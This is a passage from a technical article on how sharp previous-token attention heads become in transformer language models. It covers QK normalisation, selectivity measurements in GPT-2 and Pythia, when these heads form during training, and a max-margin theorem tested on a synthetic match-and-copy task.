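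*IMU-1* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes this kind of normalisation with a learned gain that starts at 1. Google's Gemma 3 models (2025) also normalise inside attention, according to *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*. *DeepSeek-V4* normalises the queries and the shared key-value entries, and its developers report that this keeps the logits from exploding.

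Clipping takes effect only when logits become too large. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) defines a version that calculates the largest possible logit by multiplying the lengths of the longest query and the longest key, then dividing by √d. If the result exceeds a threshold, the method shrinks queries and keys by the same factor until the largest possible logit equals the threshold. For example, if that logit is 400 and the threshold is 100, the method halves the queries and keys. Kimi K2, a 2025 model from Moonshot AI, used a related method, QK-Clip, with a threshold of 100, according to *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation*. DeepSeek-V4 does without QK-Clip because of the model's normalisation.

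A threshold of 100 rules out an infinite logit gap but still allows very sharp attention. Putting 99.9% of attention on one key among a million requires a gap of only about 21. Capping passes each logit through a smooth function such as c·tanh(z/c), which keeps it between −c and c. A cap of similar size also allows a gap this large, but capping shrinks the gradient as a logit nears the cap, so training slows before the head reaches the bound.

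*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* adds weight decay to the weights of its normalisation layers. Where such a layer sets the scale of queries or keys, decay pulls its gain towards zero. The gain should then settle where the benefit of a wider gap balances the decay, as the logits did in the eight-key example, and the head can still be sharp there.

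## How sharp trained previous-token heads are

The limits on real training allow almost any sharpness short of one-hot, so we can only find out how sharp previous-token heads become by measuring them. Some trained heads appear to put about 99% of their attention on the previous token, while many others favour it less strongly.

### The previous-token score

The usual measure is the previous-token score, the average attention weight on the token just before the query:

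score = (1/N) Σₜ aₜ,ₜ₋₁

The sum runs over N query positions, and researchers usually average over many texts as well. A one-hot previous-token head scores 1. The score of a head that attends evenly depends on the context length, because a query at position t gives each visible token a weight of 1/t. Its average score is 0.23 over positions 2 to 9 and 0.006 over positions 2 to 1,025.

Heads with the same score can behave very differently. Here are three that all score 0.8 with 100 visible tokens:

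- The first always gives 0.8 to the previous token and 0.2 to the token two back, a logit gap of only 1.4.
- The second also gives 0.8 to the previous token, but spreads the rest evenly over the other 98 earlier tokens and the current one. Its gap is about 6.
- The third gives all its attention to the previous token at 80% of positions and to the first token in the text at the other 20%.

The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is of the third kind, so its score mostly reflects how often apostrophes occur. The score is also insensitive to differences near 1. Raising every weight from 0.99 to 0.9999 widens the logit gap by 4.6 but adds only 0.01 to the score, and one failed query in a hundred would cancel that increase.

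### Rough and sharp heads in GPT-2 small

Interpretability researchers have studied previous-token heads most closely in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads and a learned vector for each of 1,024 positions. Much of this research is informal, and the model is old, but the findings show how such heads can work.

In 69 of the 144 heads, the previous token gets more attention on average than the token at any other offset. Few of these heads are sharp. L3H3 (head 3 in layer 3, counting from 0) gives the previous token about twice as much attention as all other tokens together, which implies a weight of about 0.67. L4H11 gives it about 100 times as much, which implies a weight of about 0.99. These figures may be too high, because the ranking behind them compares the previous token only with the second most attended offset.

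These heads rely on positional information that earlier layers build up, rather than simply looking up the vector for the previous position. When researchers averaged the positional vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring tokens shared one vector, the attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 hardly changed. The model's predictions began to fail only with groups of 50 or 100. In another test, the researchers left the vectors alone but stopped every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3, which disrupted L4H11. The causal mask lets earlier layers build up positional information, because a head that attends evenly to everything before it produces an output that changes with the amount of preceding text.

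The positional vectors lie along a helix in the input and, in a different form, in later layers. L2H2's query points along the curve toward later positions, so more recent tokens get higher logits. The mask removes future tokens, and the head lowers the logit of any token that matches the current one, which leaves the previous token with the highest logit.

This is a more efficient way to separate neighbours than pointing the query straight at the previous position. In the earlier example of 1,024 keys on a circle, pointing at one of them gave it a lead of only 0.000019 times the scale of the logits. A query along the tangent makes each key lead the one before it by about 0.006 times the scale, over 300 times as much. (On a full circle the logits would start to rise again a quarter turn back, so the head would need some other way to suppress distant tokens.)

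The logits in L2H2 fall with distance, at least among nearby tokens, whereas the margin solution for orthonormal keys gives all unselected positions equal logits. If they fell by the same amount at every step, the attention weights would shrink geometrically, and the gap needed for a given weight would not depend on the context length. The next table compares equal logits with steadily falling ones, ignoring the current token.

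| Weight on the previous token | Gap to the token two back, steady fall | Gap with equal logits, 100 earlier tokens | Gap with equal logits, 1,000 earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 11.5 |

So a head whose logits fall with distance can be fairly sharp even when its second-highest logit is only slightly below the highest. Most of the remaining attention then goes to the tokens just before the previous one.

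L4H11 is closer to the equal-logit shape, because its logits stand out at offset 1. It seems to combine the outputs of at least six rougher heads in layers 1 to 3. Averaging the positional information in groups of ten just before L2H2 badly damaged its pattern, but doing the same just before L4H11 had little effect. A sharp head can therefore depend on several rougher ones, and a theorem about a single layer with fixed keys does not cover that case.

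L4H11 also has trouble when two consecutive tokens are identical. This fits the mechanism, since the earlier heads suppress tokens that match the current one, which in this case include the previous token. The head is therefore not purely positional, although its average pattern looks positional.

L4H11's attention affects the model's output. One prompt led the model to repeat the word "turtle" with 99% probability. Researchers then doubled the head's output and redirected its attention so that an induction head would find "pirate" instead. The probability of "turtle" fell to 26%, and "pirate" rose to 65%. The doubling makes the head's normal influence hard to judge.

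### Positional kernels

An average over texts mixes the effects of position and content. A positional kernel separates them by splitting each key into a positional part Pⱼ and a content part Eⱼ. The exponential of a logit is then a product:

exp(q · (Pⱼ + Eⱼ)/√d) = exp(q · Pⱼ/√d) × exp(q · Eⱼ/√d)

The kernel is the softmax of the positional part alone. In the first layer, it is the attention pattern the head would have if every token in the text were the same. For later layers, researchers estimate the positional part by averaging the keys at each position over about 500 texts, which works only if the average content is similar at all positions.

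The kernels of GPT-2 small are sharply local, slowly decaying or nearly uniform. In the first layer, heads 3, 4 and 7 are local and attend mainly to about the five preceding tokens. They seem to help the model recognise words and phrases that span several tokens. Six other heads have attention that decays over about 50 tokens, and together they produce something like a summary of the recent text. The kernels keep much the same shape when the query changes, and the local ones also keep it when the query's position changes.

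The three local heads show that a head can favour nearby tokens without coming to favour just one. If a head helps to recognise a word of three or four tokens, attending only to the previous token would discard useful information. But the local heads' content terms vary a lot, so their attention on a particular text can be much more concentrated than the kernel.

One summary of a kernel is its effective token count, 1/Σⱼ πⱼ², where πⱼ is the kernel's weight on position j. The count is 5 when attention is split equally among five tokens and 1 when it is one-hot. But it doesn't show where the attention goes. A head with 0.67 of its attention on the previous token has a count of 2 if the rest falls off geometrically and about 2.25 if the rest is spread over a thousand tokens.

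### Near-one-hot heads in other models

When a head is very sharp, the ratio between two attention weights is more informative than the score. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) measured such a ratio, called selectivity, on 256-token sequences. Each of three language models had one head with extreme selectivity for the previous token.

Xu's printed formula divides the weight on the previous token by the weight it would have under even attention. With 256 tokens, that ratio can't exceed 255, but the reported values are far higher. They make sense if the divisor is the average weight on the other tokens, which is how Xu describes the calculation for a smaller model in the same paper. The natural logarithm of the ratio is then the logit gap the head would have if all the other logits were equal. The last two columns assume this reading.

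| Model | Head | Reported selectivity | Implied weight on the previous token | Implied logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124 million parameters | L6H9 | 27,776 | 0.991 | 10.2 |
| Pythia, 160 million | L3H2 | 81,792 | 0.997 | 11.3 |
| Pythia, 410 million | L5H2 | 23,634 | 0.989 | 10.1 |

The true weights could be lower if the average leaves out some positions, such as the first token. But the results resemble those for GPT-2 small, where the sharpest head is also a few layers up. Xu suggests that training compresses one degree of freedom per model into a single, nearly perfect previous-token head. This is speculative, since the three models are small and two are from the same family.

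Most heads labeled "previous-token" are probably much less sharp. Xu assigns a head to a class if its selectivity is at least 30, and a previous-token head to a circuit if its selectivity is at least 100. On the same reading, these thresholds correspond to weights of only 0.11 and 0.28. Xu examined 30 heads of the 124-million-parameter model in detail, and nine were previous-token heads. Seven of these kept that label at all five query positions tested, and most disagreements in the test were between attending to the previous token and to the current one.

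Weak previous-token heads also occur in newer models. The one that Du and colleagues studied in Qwen3-8B rarely put more than 14% of its attention on the previous token.

Xu also tested whether individual previous-token heads matter for induction. The 124-million-parameter model predicted the right token in 16.1% of cases on a synthetic induction task. Removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered this by at most one percentage point, whereas removing any one of three induction heads lowered it by five to ten points. Other heads may have compensated for the removed ones, but the small effect suggests that the training loss puts little pressure on each of these three previous-token heads to become sharper, at least on this task. Xu did not remove L6H9, the sharpest previous-token head, in this test.

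### When the heads form

Public checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, show that previous-token attention appears early. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. In all three models, previous-token and induction heads first passed their selectivity thresholds within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint comes after 0.39% of training, so its heads may have formed sooner.

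A head can pass the threshold of 100 without being nearly one-hot, so these dates mark when the preference for offset 1 appears rather than when it becomes sharp. Feucht and colleagues plot attention scores throughout training for OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, but for heads that copy text, not for the previous-token heads that help them.

Heavy attention to the first token mostly develops later in training. In OLMo 1B, induction heads were in place by 23 billion training tokens, while the share of heads that attend mainly to the first token rose from 7% to 70% between 117 billion and 264 billion. This could lower the previous-token scores of some heads late in training, except in layers 0 and 1, where Xu found no heads that attend mainly to the first token at any checkpoint in any of the three models.

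The order in which heads form is less clear. In the 124-million-parameter model, Xu recorded when each head's output began to vary in many directions from one input to the next. The five induction heads reached this point between steps 800 and 1,000, and the nine previous-token heads between steps 800 and 4,600. The later previous-token heads are unlikely to have helped the induction heads form, unless they already attended to the previous token before their outputs became this varied. They may serve other purposes.

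### Gaussian Match-and-Copy

Language data make it hard to isolate what a previous-token head contributes. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal therefore designed *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, a task that contains little besides the need for one. Each example has four parts:

1. The context consists of T independent random vectors, e₁ to e_T, with Gaussian entries.
2. The generator picks a hidden position m from 1 to T − 1, with equal probability.
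3. The last vector in the sequence, the query, is correlated with eₘ and with no other vector in the context.
4. The target is a fixed linear transformation of eₘ₊₁, the vector after the match, plus a little noise.

For example, if the query is correlated with the third vector, the model must output a transformed copy of the fourth. It can't memorise which vector follows which, because every example uses new vectors. It can identify the matching vector only by its correlation with the query. A transformer can solve the task by combining a previous-token head with an induction head.

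The main experiments used two-layer models with nine heads per layer, in the style of Llama 3 and GPT-2, trained with AdamW for 1,000 steps. The loss stayed flat at first, dropped suddenly and flattened again. The highest previous-token score of any head stayed near chance at first, then rose close to 1 as the loss fell. In one run with T = 8, no previous-token or induction heads had formed at step 120. By step 200, the first layer had previous-token heads and the second had induction heads. Even averaged over all nine heads, the first layer's attention was concentrated on the previous token.

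Gonon and colleagues varied the depth from 2 to 32 layers, the context up to 1,024 vectors, the dimension up to 1,024, the strength of the correlation, the batch size and the learning rate. Every model that solved the task had high previous-token and induction scores. Harder tasks and poor settings delayed the drop in the loss, made it more gradual or prevented the model from learning. Models with one layer never solved the task, although their scores rose somewhat.

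The learned heads also worked on different data. Gonon and colleagues trained a model on the Gaussian task, froze its attention and feed-forward layers, and trained only new input and output layers on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The model reached 90% accuracy with a third of the computation needed to train from scratch. This suggests that the previous-token head depends little on the content of the vectors.

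A sharp head helps in this task because mixed copies make the match harder to find. In the main run, the correlation between the query and its match is 0.69. For vectors of 16 entries and length about 1, the query's dot product with an unrelated vector varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.25.

If the previous-token head is exact, the matching copy has an average lead of 0.69, or 2.8 standard deviations of an unrelated copy. If the head puts 0.8 on the previous vector and 0.2 on the one two back, the copy with most of the match averages 0.56, and the copy at the next position averages 0.14 because some of the match leaks into it. The lead falls to 0.42, or 2.0 standard deviations. The induction head can't recover the difference by scaling up its logits, since that would also scale up the noise, although other first-layer heads might help cancel the leak.

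In the Gaussian task, unlike in the long sequences discussed earlier, a sharp head lowers the loss. The experiments therefore support the view that the data create the head, but they can't show that training would sharpen it if doing so didn't lower the loss.

### The theorem about the matching head

Gonon and colleagues also prove a max-margin result, but for the induction head. They replace the first layer with an exact previous-token head, which is the same as shifting the second layer's keys by one position. The query is now an exact copy of eₘ, and the target is eₘ₊₁ itself. The value matrix is fixed, and gradient descent on squared error trains only the merged query-key matrix W. The margin problem is to find the W with the smallest Frobenius norm that satisfies

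(eₘ − eₜ) · W eₘ ≥ 1

for every wrong position t in every training example.

With squared error, a weighted average of wrong vectors could equal the target. If the target were 1 and two wrong vectors were 0 and 2, attending equally to those two would give zero error with finite weights. The theorem therefore assumes that no target is a weighted average of the wrong vectors in its example. The loss can then approach zero only if attention to the right position approaches 1.

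The data must also meet three conditions. Some W must satisfy all the constraints, the constraints that hold with equality at the solution must be linearly independent, and the differences between the wrong vectors and the target must all point roughly the same way. For Gaussian vectors, these conditions are likely to hold when the dimension is large compared with the context length and the number of examples.

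The remaining conditions concern the training run. The loss must approach zero, and the sum of the squared gradients must stay finite. Late in training, the closest competitors must dominate the gradient, and the interaction terms that squared error introduces must stabilize. If all the conditions hold, W grows without bound and its direction approaches the max-margin solution. Gonon and colleagues do not prove that typical runs meet the last group of conditions. With cross-entropy on the matching position, the result follows from standard arguments without them, and the norm of W grows twice as fast.

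Gonon and colleagues checked the conditions in one run with 16-dimensional vectors, four context vectors and eight training examples. Over 40,000 steps, W aligned closely with the max-margin solution and its norm grew at the predicted rate. In other configurations, the cosine similarity between the two generally reached 0.8 to 0.95 (angles of 37 to 18 degrees). This alignment is substantial, since a random direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.06 for matrices of this size. But the researchers could not tell whether these runs were converging slowly or approaching a different direction.

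The theorem assumes an exact previous-token head, so it can't explain why one becomes sharp. It doesn't explain the choice of offset either, because the proof works for any fixed one-to-one pairing of positions, such as copying the vector three places after the match, if the keys shift accordingly.

### Observations that separate the accounts

A previous-token score that rises close to 1 as the loss falls is consistent with three explanations. Training could be widening a margin, values and attention could be reinforcing each other, or the task could reward a clean copy of the previous token. The early appearance of these heads in language models doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, because under all three, attention can concentrate quickly once offset 1 becomes useful.

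Differences between heads in the same model are more informative. L3H3 and L4H11 in GPT-2 small had the same training data, optimiser and number of steps, and both use softmax, yet L4H11 is much sharper, so a general tendency of softmax towards one-hot attention does not explain the difference. The demands of the data could explain it if the heads do different jobs. Margin theory could also explain it, because the earlier layers provide L4H11 with keys that separate the previous token more clearly, so weights of the same size produce a wider gap. To decide between these explanations, one could calculate the widest margin that each head's keys allow and compare it with its actual gap.

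Changes in heads late in training are harder to reconcile with the simplest theorems. In the value-softmax model, the leading key never loses its lead. But Xu found that, of all the heads that were induction heads either early in training or in the final model, only about a third were induction heads at both points. Some strong early induction heads lost their pattern and became attention sinks. This shows that a sharp head in a real model need not keep sharpening, but it does not rule out the same feedback in previous-token heads, because Xu's finding concerns induction heads and the theorem covers only a single layer whose inputs do not change.

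Tracking selectivity through late training would test the theories more directly. With fixed token scores and a constant step size, gradient descent should increase selectivity about tenfold when training lasts ten times as long. Under the scan-and-snap slowdown, the increase should be much smaller, and a head that has reached its best finite gap should not change at all. Xu reports that when the 124-million-parameter model, after 17,600 steps, was trained for another 8,000 on a second text collection, the selectivity of its induction heads stayed roughly constant. With fixed scores, it should have risen by about 45%, but a rise of that size might not show clearly over such a short period.

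Comparing softmax and sigmoid models could show whether competition between keys adds to the sharpness. Varre and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter models but combined all types of head, so a more specific test would compare only the fixed-offset heads, after dividing the sigmoid weights by their sum. These heads should be about equally sharp in both models if the data alone determine their sharpness, but sharper in the softmax model if competition matters, even when the two models predict text equally well.
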